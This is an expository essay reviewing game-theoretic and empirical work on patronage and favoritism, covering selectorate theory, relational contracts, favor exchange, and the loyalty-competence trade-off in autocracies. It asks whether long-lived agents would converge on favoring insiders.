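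The challenger's preference for certain supporters, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call affinity, need not come from human feelings. It can be anything from personal friendship to a shared ideology, and the result holds even when affinities are vanishingly small. Any set of supporters of the right size can then serve as the coalition, so a coalition of five drawn from ten supporters could be any of 252 sets. The model assumes only that a new leader will have some reason to prefer certain people and that nobody can predict whom. An agent without feelings could also have such a reason, for example if it finds some partners easier to monitor than others.

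So an agent that needs allies does not necessarily practise favoritism. The second premise holds for an agent that needs a small coalition, and a large pool of replacements lets that agent keep its supporters loyal with smaller rewards. An agent that needs many supporters does better by providing public goods, even if it is just as selfish and eager to stay in power.

This reassuring half of the result has a gap that matters most for long-lived agents. Let W be 50 and S be 1,000, with δ = 0.9. The public good is now the cheaper way to please supporters, but a defector still enjoys it under the next leader, so the incumbent has to match the challenger's whole offer and spend all 100. If supporters could rely on her to pay them in private goods in every later round, each would stay for about 0.52 a round, or 26 for all fifty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rule out this arrangement by assuming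 that players respond only to the current situation and never to past conduct. In their model, the leader would always replace the private goods with the cheaper public good, and supporters would foresee it. A leader with a reputation to protect might be able to sustain the arrangement, and she would then reward insiders even though her coalition was large enough for public goods.

### Why leaders try to need fewer people

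In the simplified model, a leader who relies on public goods keeps nothing for herself, while one who needs five supporters out of 1,000 keeps 90 of every 100. Leaders therefore have a strong reason to reduce W, the number of supporters they need. An agent that starts with a large coalition may work to shrink it, which supports the most ambitious reading of convergence, that favoritism returns unless something prevents it.

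While the coalition is small, enlarging it would dilute its members' share, so a king and his courtiers both want to keep the court exclusive. Past a certain size, their interests diverge. Each member already receives little in private goods, and enlarging the coalition further weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader to spend more. Courtiers may then press for wider participation while the king resists it.

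An elected leader can also depend on a small coalition. In the simplest first-past-the-post parliament, a prime minister needs half of the legislators, and each of them needs about half of the voters in a district, so the prime minister needs only about a quarter of the electorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain this in a passage that appears in *Building Blocks of Politics*, a LessWrong essay. Bloc voting reduces the number further. In many Indian constituencies, and in New York under the party boss William Tweed, a local patron could deliver a block of votes, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that politicians then had to satisfy a few patrons instead of many voters.

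A very high requirement also favors private goods. If a challenger needs 90 of 100 selectorate members, the incumbent can block him with only 11. Dividing the budget of 100 among those 11 gives each of them 9.1, while spending it on a public good is worth only 5 to each, so she returns to private goods. In the model, a rule that makes a leader very hard to replace has much the same effect as a small coalition, and public goods compare best with private goods when W is about half of S.

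### A test in Tanzania

*Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, tests the theory within a single country. It compares 119 districts after the 2005 election, in which the ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi, kept the presidency. It measures the size of the coalition the party needed in each district by the second-largest party's vote, because one more vote than that would have been enough to win.

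The government gave some districts vouchers for maize seed, which count as private goods here because it could decide who got them. Where the required coalition was 10 percent larger, the vouchers were worth about 15 percent less. Poverty had no measurable effect on who got them, although the program was supposed to respond to need. Districts with small coalitions also spent a larger share of their budgets on roads, which are useful to everyone but offer opportunities for graft. Districts with larger coalitions had more equal incomes, more homes with electricity, lower infant mortality and better access to health care, with about 2 percent more facilities for every 10 percent increase in coalition size. Seven of the eight outcomes fitted the theory, and only education spending showed no clear relation to coalition size.

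Another plausible explanation is that the vouchers went to places where the ruling party had few opponents, since a strong second party is also a strong opposition. That would still be favoritism, but not because the party needed few supporters to win. The results for public goods are harder to interpret. Towns may have both stronger opposition parties and more electricity, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's estimate for electrification adjusts for a district's population but not its density. They also had data for only one election, so they couldn't tell which clinics and power lines were there before it.

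Their account of the Tanzanian parliament shows how a government can reduce W within the rules. Voters directly filled only 232 of the parliament's 323 seats. Another 75 seats, reserved for women, went to parties in proportion to the seats they had won, and the president could count on 16 appointed or indirectly elected members. A majority required 162 votes. If X is the number of elected seats his party wins, X + 75X/232 + 16 must reach 162, so he needed 111 elected members, fewer than half of the 232. Winning more seats made him less dependent on each member. His party won about 96 more than that, which brought it about 32 more reserved seats and reduced the number of elected members whose loyalty he needed to about 80.

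### The dispute over the statistics

The theory's best-known evidence comes from a 2003 book in which the four scholars who developed it compared many countries. They reported that coalition size predicted growth, civil liberties, health and much else, even after controlling for democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that their analysis had not actually controlled for democracy.

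Large coalitions and democracy usually go together, with a correlation of about 0.8, so either could explain many of the outcomes associated with both. *The Logic of Political Survival* first used coalition size to predict each country's level of democracy, then included in its main analysis only the part of that level that coalition size did not predict. This credited any effect the two variables shared to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this method gives the same estimated effect of coalition size as leaving democracy out altogether.

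The correction changed many results. In the original analysis, going from the smallest to the largest coalition raised government spending by about 2.3 percent of national income. With democracy and income properly included, the same change lowered spending by about 4.5 percent. Of 70 estimates for coalition size, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The book credited the largest coalitions with up to 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too large. They concluded that the theory had little empirical support.

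Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the other elements of democracy without the faulty procedure, and maintained that coalition size still predicts the provision of public and private goods. More than half of the original estimates had survived the correction, although Clarke and Stone point out that these effects were often modest.

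A better method can only partly solve the problem, because the theory's measure of coalition size is built from the same data used to score democracy. The theory's 2001 article had pointed out, before the dispute began, that the two measures are almost identical only at the extremes, and that the correlation among regimes in between is 0.63. But some of the differences are hard to believe. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored 0.40 for democracy and 0.75 for coalition size, although its government made apartment blocks wait for repairs if their residents voted for the opposition.

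Whether coalition size is the main cause of democracy's benefits matters for the argument about convergence. If it is, anyone who wants an agent to serve the public can change its incentives by making it depend on more people. But if those benefits come mainly from a free press, independent courts or citizens' habits, an agent could answer to a large coalition and still practise favoritism. The model gives good reasons to think coalition size is the main cause, but the comparisons between countries don't settle the question.

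### Counting an autocrat's supporters

Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, object to applying the theory to autocracies. A selectorate and a winning coalition may not exist in any definite sense where succession has no formal rules or nobody follows them. A dictator can't look up how many generals he needs, as a president can look up the required votes in an election law, and he may not know until some of them turn against him. A theorist who infers the coalition from who received favors is arguing in a circle, because the theory was supposed to predict who would receive them.

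By 2009, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had separated the nominal selectorate, everyone with a legal say in choosing the leader, from the true selectorate, those who play a real part in the choice. In a one-party state, the true selectorate may be the members of the party. This distinction helps with countries like the Soviet Union, where voting meant little, but it doesn't provide a rule for counting W, the number of people a ruler cannot do without. The lack of a rule weakens the claim that W is small in any particular autocracy more than it weakens the model itself, which shows what follows if W is small.

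Even a complete list of office holders would not show how many supporters a ruler needs. If he divided cabinet posts among ethnic groups in proportion to their numbers, that would be evidence against the view that an autocrat rewards only his own group, but weaker evidence against the claim that leaders practise patronage. A cabinet post is a private good, and a minister from a distant region may hold it because he can deliver that region's support, whether or not he is fit for the job. A proportional division also would not mean that ordinary members of each group benefit. A president who wins over one powerful man in every region may still need only a few dozen supporters, even though his coalition looks broad.

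### The effect of time in office

The original model assumes that a new leader immediately learns which supporters suit her and reshuffles her coalition. Gradual learning is more realistic for a long-lived agent. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) assumes that she begins with some supporters she would not want to keep if she knew them better. In each period she has a probability q of recognizing any one of them, and she replaces those she recognizes. Fewer unwanted supporters remain over time, so each member becomes less likely to lose his place.

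Suppose that half of her first supporters are unwanted and q is 0.2. A supporter's chance of losing his place is 10 percent in the first period. After ten rounds of purges, about 90 percent of those left are people she wants, and the chance has fallen to about 2 percent. A safer place is worth more, so supporters become more loyal. The leader uses this loyalty partly to make her position more secure and partly to spend less on benefits.

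The mix of benefits also changes. In this version ordinary people can rebel, and a new leader has an extra reason to provide public goods because they make rebellion less likely. Later, when her supporters are loyal enough to suppress a rebellion, fewer people think one is worth attempting, so that reason weakens. Melnick and colleagues predict that total benefits and public goods will both decline over a leader's time in office, while private goods will make up a growing share of the total.

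The test of this prediction used data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Private goods were measured by public-sector corruption, and public goods by the even-handedness of public services. The index of total benefits also included freedom of assembly. The changes went in the predicted direction but were small. Between a leader's first and tenth year, total benefits fell by about 0.05 on the index, or 13 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much countries differ. Increasing coalition size from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised benefits by 0.34, about seven times as much. Freedom of assembly fell by 17 percent of a standard deviation over the same nine years, and torture became more common.

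The evidence linking tenure to the mix of goods is weak. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with her own earlier years, the results for assembly and torture held up, but those for total benefits, public goods and the private share were no longer statistically significant. This may be because average tenure was only about four years, which leaves few years to compare for each leader. The weaker result could also mean that relying on private goods helps leaders last longer, as selectorate theory predicts, and not that lasting longer makes leaders rely on them. The tests also leave Clarke and Stone's criticism unresolved, because the tests control for wealth, population and growth but not for democracy.

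Even if the estimate is right, time alone would not turn a public-spirited ruler into a patron. Melnick and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, so each tenfold increase has the same effect. If that pattern continued far beyond any human career, total benefits in a leader's hundredth year would be about 0.10 below their first-year level, which is less than a third of the effect of the change in coalition size. However, the estimates come from mortal leaders. In the model, even a supporter with a secure place may lose it when the leader dies, because a successor may have no use for him. A patron that could not die would remove this risk, and so could keep the same clients with smaller rewards.

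## Why repeated dealings divide partners into insiders and outsiders

Selectorate theory explains how many people a leader rewards, but not why she would keep the same people when abler ones are available. The third premise of the argument for convergence is that she would. Two economic models give reasons for this that don't depend on relatives, group feeling or human psychology. In the first, a patron refuses cheaper outsiders because she has to give every new partner a reason not to rob her. In the second, members of a group trade favors at everyone else's expense. The models differ on what happens when the agents become more patient, which is the case that matters for an agent that expects to last.

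### The cost of a first deal

A relational contract is an agreement that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they value future dealings. Board (2011), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Loyalty*, studies such contracts between one patron and many possible partners. In each round, she picks a partner and pays a cost to set him to work. The cost varies by partner and round, so the cheapest choice keeps changing. The partner then produces something worth v, and only the hope of future business stops him from keeping all of it.

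Suppose v is 2. A partner who keeps everything gets 2 and never works for the patron again. He will stay honest only if honesty is worth at least 2 to him each time she uses him, counting what he keeps today and what he expects to earn later. If he has no better use for his time, he would have worked for almost nothing, so nearly all of this 2 is rent, the amount a partner earns above the least he would have accepted to take part.

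The patron can spread the rent over many rounds. With a discount factor δ of 0.98, a partner she used in every round could keep 0.04 each time, which is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.98) = 2 in total. A partner she used less often would have to keep more each time, but the total, counted from his first job, would still be 2. The patron commits herself to this sum once per partner, however often she uses him afterwards, because the share he expects from his next job keeps him honest in this one.

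The rent therefore acts as a fixed cost of starting a relationship. When choosing among her existing partners, whom Board calls insiders, the patron picks the cheapest. She is biased against outsiders because each one would add another 2 to her costs.

The patron can hire a cheaper outsider now, or use an insider this round and treat the outsider as an insider from the next round on. Waiting postpones the outsider's rent by at least one round, which saves at least v − δv, or v(1 − δ). The patron therefore always refuses an outsider whose cost advantage is smaller than v(1 − δ), which is 0.04 in the example.

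This is only the minimum bias. A patron with several insiders may be able to put off the rent for a very long time, and then the outsider has to offer much more. Suppose that each insider's cost in each round is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that there are so many outsiders that one of them can always do today's job for nothing. With v = 2 and δ = 0.98, the patron's best policy is as follows:

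| Insiders she already has | Cost advantage an outsider needs | Chance that she takes one on in a given round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | about 0.01% |
| 6 | no advantage is enough | 0 |

A patron who is just starting out is quite open to newcomers. After a few dozen rounds she probably has four or five insiders and almost never admits anyone else, although her tastes and the outsiders' abilities have not changed. An observer who arrived late would see a closed circle and might assume its members were friends.

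Her refusals count as favoritism under the stranger test. The outsider would have done the job at a lower cost, and he is no less honest than the insiders, since any of them would steal if it paid. He lacks only an existing relationship with the patron. The rent is an expense for her but a gain for her partner, so society loses only the difference in costs when she turns down a cheaper outsider. This loss is modest once the circle is full, because the cheapest of six insiders costs only 0.14 on average.

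In Board's model, when a firm pays its old supplier 102 although a newcomer asks 100, a proven record would not help the newcomer, because his character is not in doubt and anyone in his place would face the same temptation. Paying for admission in advance would help him, since his payment would cover the rent. It would also help if someone could enforce the contract, which may be possible between AI systems that can verify each other's commitments.

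The patron is also tempted to break her word. An insider hands over most of today's proceeds because she has promised him future work, but once she has the money, she could give that work to someone else. Board shows that the arrangement is self-enforcing only if she is patient enough. If she hired the cheapest candidate every time, people would soon stop believing her promises, so her bias toward insiders is partly a matter of keeping her word.

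### When honest partners fail

*Networked Markets and Relational Contracts* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2017) extends Board's idea to a market with many buyers, where an order sometimes fails through no fault of the supplier. The buyer can't tell an accident from a theft, so she has to take away the supplier's favored status in either case. Otherwise every thief would claim to have had an accident. In the contracts the paper analyzes, the buyer gives insiders priority and treats them equally. She looks for an outsider only when no insider is available and the circle of insiders is not too large.

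The buyer can keep only a limited number of insiders because she has only so much future business to promise. Suppose a supplier who delivers keeps half the value of the order, the buyer divides her orders evenly among her insiders, she replaces anyone she drops at once, and δ is 0.9. If no orders fail by accident, she can keep nine suppliers honest. If one in ten fails, she can keep seven, and if three in ten fail, only three. When accidents are more frequent, a supplier expects to lose his place sooner, so she has to offer him a larger share of her orders while he has it.

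Insecurity can therefore lead people to deal with fewer partners even if they don't become more attached to them. In a recession, when more orders fail, buyers drop some suppliers and rely more heavily on the rest. Buyers are slow to replace the suppliers they dropped after the recession, because they need time to find new partners and must keep giving priority to the ones they kept.

Elliott and colleagues point to several markets in which people deal repeatedly with the same partners, including overnight lending between banks and the trade in farm produce in Madagascar. The model predicts this habit, but the habit on its own is weak evidence for the model. A bank may return to the same lender because it has learned something about that lender or because searching for another takes time, and neither reason requires anyone to earn a rent.

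### Favors at the expense of outsiders

Board's patron excludes outsiders to protect herself from theft. In Bramoullé and Goyal's model, nobody can steal, so every agent could safely hire an outsider. The agents favor their own group because friction in the bargaining leaves an outside expert with a rent, which the group can capture by hiring a less productive member instead. In the earlier example, where an insider produced L = 0.8 and the expert produced 1, a favor left the giver 0.05 worse off and society 0.20 worse off, but made the group 0.15 better off.

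Two groups facing each other are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With two groups of ten, if one starts to practise favoritism, its members' expected income rises by about 8 percent and the other group's falls by about 18 percent. The second group can recover part of its loss by doing the same, but then everyone earns about 11 percent less than if both groups had hired the experts.

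The giver must also be willing to lose 0.05 today. Bramoullé and Goyal assume that a member who refuses to do favors gets none from then on, although the others still hire him when he is the expert. A threat to stop dealing with him entirely would not be credible, because the others would hurt themselves by turning away the best person for the job.

Suppose 20 people are divided into a group of five that trades favors and a group of 15 that doesn't. Each member of the small group can expect a net gain of about 0.006 per round from trading favors. At δ = 0.9, all future rounds together are worth nine times as much as one round today, so the exchange is worth about 0.053 to him, just enough to justify giving up 0.05 to do a favor now. In a group of 15, the expected gain would be only about 0.002 per round, or 0.018 in total, so he would hire the expert instead. The result is the same for any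 amount of friction above zero, because more friction increases what he gives up by doing a favor and the value of future favors in the same proportion.

Small groups find this easier partly because a large group is more likely to include the expert already. Hiring him is then no favor, so the members have fewer occasions to trade favors and less to gain from trading them. Competition for the next favor does not fully explain the difference. In a group twice as large, each member competes with about twice as many others, but the group also receives about twice as many opportunities to share out, so the two effects cancel.

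This changes when opportunities and expertise are unevenly distributed. If the group of five controlled every opportunity and never included the expert, its members could sustain favoritism at any δ above 0.625, compared with about 0.89 when chance decides both. Society would also lose the most in this case, 0.20 in every round instead of in about one round in five. Bramoullé and Goyal compare this to crony capitalism, in which a ruling family controls licenses and contracts but has no special skill in business. One of their examples is Tunisia under President Ben Ali, where his and his wife's relatives took over economic opportunities and granted one another privileges.

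### What patience does

In both models δ measures patience, and an agent with a long future can be patient. The table below compares the patron from the first example with the population of 20 from the second. The patron's partners produce 2 and her insiders cost between 0 and 1, while in the population L = 0.8. The patron's figures are for the case where she keeps her promises.

| δ | Cost advantage below which the patron always refuses an outsider | Most insiders she will ever take on | Largest group that can trade favors | Largest such group if outsiders retaliate |
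|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 31 | 19 | none |

Patience makes the patron less biased. She pays the rent of a new partner once, but saves by having one more insider to choose from for as long as she keeps dealing, so a patient patron finds more relationships worth starting. She also wastes much less by ignoring outsiders when she has more insiders, because the cheapest of two insiders costs 0.33 on average and the cheapest of 31 only 0.03. But the number of insiders still has a limit, and anyone outside when she reaches it stays outside.

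Patience has the opposite effect on the exchange of favors. The giver loses something now and benefits later, so people who care more about the future can sustain the exchange in larger groups. At δ = 0.999, any group that leaves out at least one person could sustain it.

But outsiders can be patient too, as the last column of the table shows. They may threaten to practise favoritism if the other group starts. The threat is credible only if they could sustain favoritism among themselves. At δ = 0.9 a group of 15 cannot, so the group of five can ignore the threat. At δ = 0.98 the 15 could carry it out, and at δ = 0.999 every group faces a credible threat. The threat protects outsiders only if they coordinate on a common response. If they don't, or if the threat fails and both groups practise favoritism, everyone loses. The model doesn't predict which of these outcomes patient agents would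 reach.

A long life can therefore make the conditions for the third premise either more or less likely to hold. The longer a patron who fears theft expects to last, the less reason she has to practise favoritism, but a group that lives off its neighbors has more opportunity to practise it the longer it lasts, at least until the neighbors organize.

Both models also assume that everyone is equally patient, which is doubtful when a long-lived patron depends on short-lived partners. As in selectorate theory, patient clients need less to stay loyal. A partner with a discount factor of 0.9 who could steal 2 in any round has to keep at least 0.20 every round to stay loyal, however patient the patron is. The reassuring half of the table therefore applies only to a patron whose partners are also patient.

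### Keeping accounts in the laboratory

People in laboratory experiments trade favors, though less systematically than the theory would allow. Degan, Li and Xie (2024), in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*, had pairs of subjects play a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.85. In each round, both players decided at the same time whether to do the other a favor. A favor was worth 10 to the receiver. It cost the giver 1 with a probability of 45 percent, and otherwise 11 or 15, depending on the version of the game. The two players never had the low cost in the same round, and each knew only his own cost.

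The pair does best if each player helps whenever it costs him 1 and never otherwise, which earns each an average of 4.05 per round. But self-interested players can't sustain this policy, because a player whose cost is low can pretend it was high and the other can't detect the lie.

Partners can solve part of the problem by keeping a running account of favors. Under one such rule, a player who is two favors ahead may stop helping until he gets one back. This rule is worth 3.48 per round, compared with 2.86 when the limit is one favor. The higher limit is better because players can keep helping for longer, but it also requires more patience. A pair with a long future could therefore tolerate larger debts and come closer to the best outcome. Such an account also ties the two partners together, since a newcomer has no credit to draw on.

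Subjects scored an average of 63 percent on an index of how much they gained from the exchange. Degan and colleagues estimate that two simple policies together explained more than 61 percent of the behavior in every version of the game. One was never to help, and the other was to help whenever the cost was low, which requires trusting a partner who could cheat unnoticed. Between 10 and 30 percent of the behavior fitted the rule that lets a player stop helping when he is too far ahead. This share rose by about ten percentage points when the screen showed the balance of favors, although players could have worked out the balance themselves.

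Almost no subjects followed a rule that required the player who was too far in debt to help even at a high cost, although when a costly favor cost 11, that rule was stable and earned players more than letting the creditor stop helping. Subjects seem to have disliked very costly favors even when committing to them would have earned more on average. This is some reason to doubt that human groups trade favors as readily as Bramoullé and Goyal's agents do. But the experiment did not test favoritism itself, because it had no third party who lost by the exchange and no better-qualified outsider to turn away. It shows that people will do favors in the hope of a return, which is a precondition for favoritism.

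### Friends on a fruit farm

Outsiders did lose in a study that varied how much favoritism cost the person who practised it. For *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) changed how a large British fruit farm paid its managers. The managers and pickers were university students from eight Eastern European countries who lived on the farm for about 100 days. Each manager supervised about 20 pickers, who earned more if they picked more. The manager decided who got the rows with the most fruit and whose full crates to replace first. Leaving a picker without an empty crate for five minutes in every hour would reduce his output by about 8 percent.

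The researchers counted a picker as connected to a manager if they had the same nationality, lived close to each other on the farm or had arrived at about the same time. A senior employee assigned people to the fields each day, so the same picker worked under a connected manager on some days and an unconnected one on others. Comparing the same picker across these days meant that the results could not be explained by abler pickers making more friends.

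When managers earned a fixed wage, a picker was 9.5 percent more productive on days with a connected manager, according to the 2006 version of the study by Bandiera and colleagues. The advantage was greater when the manager was connected to fewer of the other pickers in the field, as one would expect if managers had limited attention and helping one picker meant neglecting another. The researchers then added a bonus based on the average productivity of a manager's pickers, and the advantage of being connected disappeared. Managers now gave their attention to the ablest pickers, whether or not they were connected. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, pickers of low ability became less productive under connected managers than they had been before the bonus, while able pickers became more productive, especially those with no connection to their manager.

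The managers evidently already knew who the good pickers were, or could find out quickly, so ignorance doesn't explain their earlier choices. It is unclear whether they acted out of affection or expected something in return, and the same is true of the siblings and friends in the bribery experiment.

The bonus may have worked so well because only a few weeks of the farm's season were left. In Bramoullé and Goyal's model, a manager withholds a favor when its cost exceeds the value of the favors she can expect in return, and she can't expect many in a few weeks. In the earlier example of a group of five in a population of 20, a charge of 0.0025 on every favor is enough to stop the exchange at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.98, the charge has to be about 0.08, more than thirty times as much. An organization whose members expect to deal with one another for decades would need correspondingly stronger incentives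 to get the same result.

Performance pay would not reduce the bias in Board's model, because his patron already keeps every gain from a better choice and bears every loss from a worse one. She still turns away the cheaper outsider because he could cheat her, and she would have to pay him a rent to trust him. The farm's managers had no such reason to prefer their friends, since an unconnected picker could not steal the fruit. Making decision-makers bear the cost of their favors removes favoritism practised at someone else's expense, but the patron would stop favoring insiders only if she could trust an outsider without the rent.

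## Paying for loyalty and information

Board's patron pays her partners so that they won't steal from her. A ruler also faces rivals who want her place, and she can't fight them off alone. She needs people who will take risks for her when a rival attacks, and people who will warn her that an attack is coming.

### The price of a captain

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagines a ruler who collects an income R each year from an island. Challengers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. When one arrives, the ruler's captains must fight, at a cost of c each. She wins with probability p, which depends on how many captains each side has. She pays her captains a yearly wage, y, which ends if she loses a fight and falls from power.

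The captains discount future pay at a yearly rate r. An r of 0.05 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95. A wage that lasts until the next challenger arrives is worth y/(r + λ). At the lowest wage he will accept, a captain gains nothing on balance by fighting, and the same will be true of every later battle. Victory is therefore worth only the pay he will collect before the next challenger arrives. He gets that pay with probability p, and it has to make up for the cost of fighting:

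p × y/(r + λ) = c, so y = c(r + λ)/p.

In Myerson's example, R is 90, r is 0.05, c is 5 and λ is 0.2, so a challenger arrives every five years on average. If each side has 30 captains, p is one half and each captain's wage is 5 × 0.25/0.5 = 2.5. The ruler pays out 75 of her 90 and keeps 15.

A captain will fight for less if he has more comrades, because they improve his chance of being on the winning side. People therefore join a leader partly because they expect others to join. A ruler with fewer than about six captains could not recruit anyone to fight against 30, even if she promised them the island's whole income.

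### Why a ruler gains from a court

Once the battle is over, the ruler doesn't need her captains until the next challenger arrives. In the example, her position is worth 100 if she keeps paying them. If she stops, she can keep all 90 a year until the next challenger defeats her, which is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360. The captains can work this out before they fight, so they won't believe her promise to keep paying them.

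Myerson calls a ruler absolute if she deals with each captain separately and can cheat one without the others finding out. If she cheated ten of her 30 captains, she would save 25 a year, but her chance of winning the next battle would fall from 50 to about 35 percent. On balance, this would raise the value of her position to about 223, and cheating the rest would raise it further. An absolute ruler can credibly promise to pay a force only when her rivals are weak, because a few captains then improve her chances enough for her to want to keep them.

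A court solves this problem by bringing the captains together, so that they notice when one of them complains or stays away. How much it helps depends on what they can do about it:

| What happens if the ruler cheats one captain | Strongest rival force against which she can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Only he deserts her (absolute ruler) | 12 captains |
| All of them desert her when the next challenger arrives (weak court) | 16 captains |
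| All of them turn on her at once (strong court) | 38 captains |

A ruler who cheated a strong court would be left with nothing, so she prefers the 100 she gets by paying. The captains know this and fight for her. Their power to bring her down therefore makes her stronger. She wins half her battles against rivals with 30 captains, while an absolute ruler can't recruit anyone. The Mamluk officers who killed Turanshah when he slighted them were a strong court in this sense.

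The exact figures depend on how much the number of captains affects who wins a battle. In the example, a side with twice as many captains as its rival wins about 74 percent of the time. Myerson shows that the advantage of a strong court holds over a wide range of assumptions, but not when numbers matter very little.

### Rewards governed by rules

Myerson's result supports the second premise of the argument for convergence, since the ruler has to reward the people who fought for her and can't offer everyone the same. But the captains' wage isn't favoritism, because a stranger who had fought would have earned it too. The captains in the model care only about their income, so they could draw pensions on a published scale while abler people governed the island. A ruler practises favoritism when she rewards her supporters with offices that others would fill better, as Lincoln did with his political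 generals.

A court enforces its members' shared expectations about what the ruler owes them, which Myerson describes as a personal constitution. Those expectations can also keep newcomers out. If the captains insist on sharing the island's income equally, each newcomer takes a full share, so they prefer a smaller group. In the example, each side then has 18 captains who receive 5 each, instead of 30 who receive 2.5 each.

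Political parties can serve as a court over a longer period. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, argue that a well-organized ruling party helps an autocrat make credible promises and keep supporters loyal. They credit Mexico's ruling party between 1930 and 1994, and China's between 1976 and 2019, with managing regular changes of leader. A client of such a party can expect his reward even after his patron retires. But they also describe these parties as machines of patronage and repression, so rules that make rewards reliable for insiders need not give outsiders a fair chance.

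### Why an able adviser is dangerous

A stronger captain is worth more to a ruler as long as he fights on her side. A more capable adviser is both more useful and riskier, because an adviser who is good at seeing danger is also good at judging when to change sides.

Egorov and Sonin, whose *Dictators and Their Viziers* introduced this problem, return to it in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026). In their model, a ruler doesn't know whether she is vulnerable. She can take a costly precaution that will certainly save her, but if she takes none and is vulnerable, she falls. She appoints an adviser who observes a sign of danger or of safety, and his competence is the probability that the sign is correct. She can't observe how well he would do under her opponents.

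A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the adviser reasons. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable one time in five. An able adviser reads the situation correctly 95 percent of the time, and a mediocre one 80 percent. When the able adviser sees a sign of danger, the probability that the ruler is vulnerable is 0.2 × 0.95/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83 percent. For the mediocre adviser, it is only 50 percent, because he raises more false alarms.

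If the adviser reports the danger, the ruler takes the precaution, survives and pays his wage. If he tells her that all is well, she does nothing. Her opponents then reward him if she falls, but if she survives, she finds out that he lied and he gets nothing. Suppose one adviser in four could expect a reward of 1.5 times his wage, and the others none. An able adviser who could expect the reward has a 0.83 chance of collecting it by lying, so the lie is worth about 1.24 times his wage (0.83 × 1.5) and he betrays her. A mediocre adviser with the same prospect is less sure of the danger, so the lie is worth only 0.75 times his wage and he tells the truth.

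The ruler can't tell which advisers have a reward waiting. If she hires able ones, she falls in 5.75 percent of periods, mostly through betrayal. If she hires mediocre ones, she falls in 4 percent, always through honest error, but she takes needless precautions much more often. With a precaution that costs 10, and leaving wages aside, her average cost per period depends on how much she would lose by falling:

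| What she loses if she falls | Average cost with able advisers | Average cost with mediocre advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| 140 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

A ruler chooses able advisers if she could retire in comfort after losing power, but mediocre ones if she would lose her life or her fortune. She could also keep a tempted able adviser honest by raising his wage by about a quarter. But she would have to give every able adviser the same raise, and she may not know how much her opponents are offering.

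Egorov and Sonin add repression to explain why the problem tends to get worse. Repressing the opposition makes a challenge less likely for now. But a successor is more likely to execute a ruler with a record of repression, because she poses a greater threat. Since she has more to lose if she is overthrown, she prefers less competent advisers. Both choices are rational, but they leave her badly informed, and her advisers' mistakes also affect decisions unrelated to keeping power.

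Egorov and Sonin's main example is Vladimir Putin, who appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high government posts and, before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, ignored military and foreign policy experts who didn't fully support it. They also discuss Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands. These cases are weak evidence on their own, because Egorov and Sonin picked them for their bad outcomes, and they concede that the United States badly underestimated the cost of its war in Iraq. Francisco Franco's appointment of capable economic reformers in the late 1950s looks like an exception, but it followed a sharp fall in repression, as one would expect from their model.

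Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2014), in *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, used a broader sample, the careers of cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa. A minister's risk of losing his post rose at first, then fell once he was entrenched. They argue that leaders' fears for their own survival largely explain why so many of these governments lacked competence.

Repression can also deprive a ruler of information by making ordinary people hide their discontent. Ronald Wintrobe argued that this leaves her less secure, and called the problem the dictator's dilemma. But Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model it in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* and point out that heavy repression also hides a dictator's true popularity from the opposition. Her opponents may not know when to challenge her, so her ignorance may do her less harm than Wintrobe supposed.

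### Where else a subordinate could go

An able subordinate may be less loyal even if he has no secret information to sell. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who chooses how loyal to be to a dictator. His loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival, and if the dictator falls, a successor may hire him. In this model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, probably because a successor has less use for them.

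Zakharov also finds that dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often. Suppose a ruler earns 20 a year, plus another 10 if she has an able minister, but an able minister is less loyal and raises the ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 5 to 10 percent. Her position is worth her yearly income divided by 1 − δ × (her chance of keeping power for the year), where δ is the weight she gives next year's income relative to this year's. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 158 with the able minister and 138 with an incompetent one. At δ = 0.99, the figures are 275 and 336, so she prefers the incompetent minister.

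Patience thus makes Zakharov's dictator more inclined to hire the incompetent, whereas Board's patron becomes more open to outsiders the longer she expects to last. They differ because the patron risks only her money, while the dictator risks her whole future, which is worth more to a patient ruler. But if the able minister added 25 a year instead of 10, the dictator would hire him at any δ. Zakharov predicts that rulers who last longer will not have better economic results, because those who hire for competence tend to lose power sooner.

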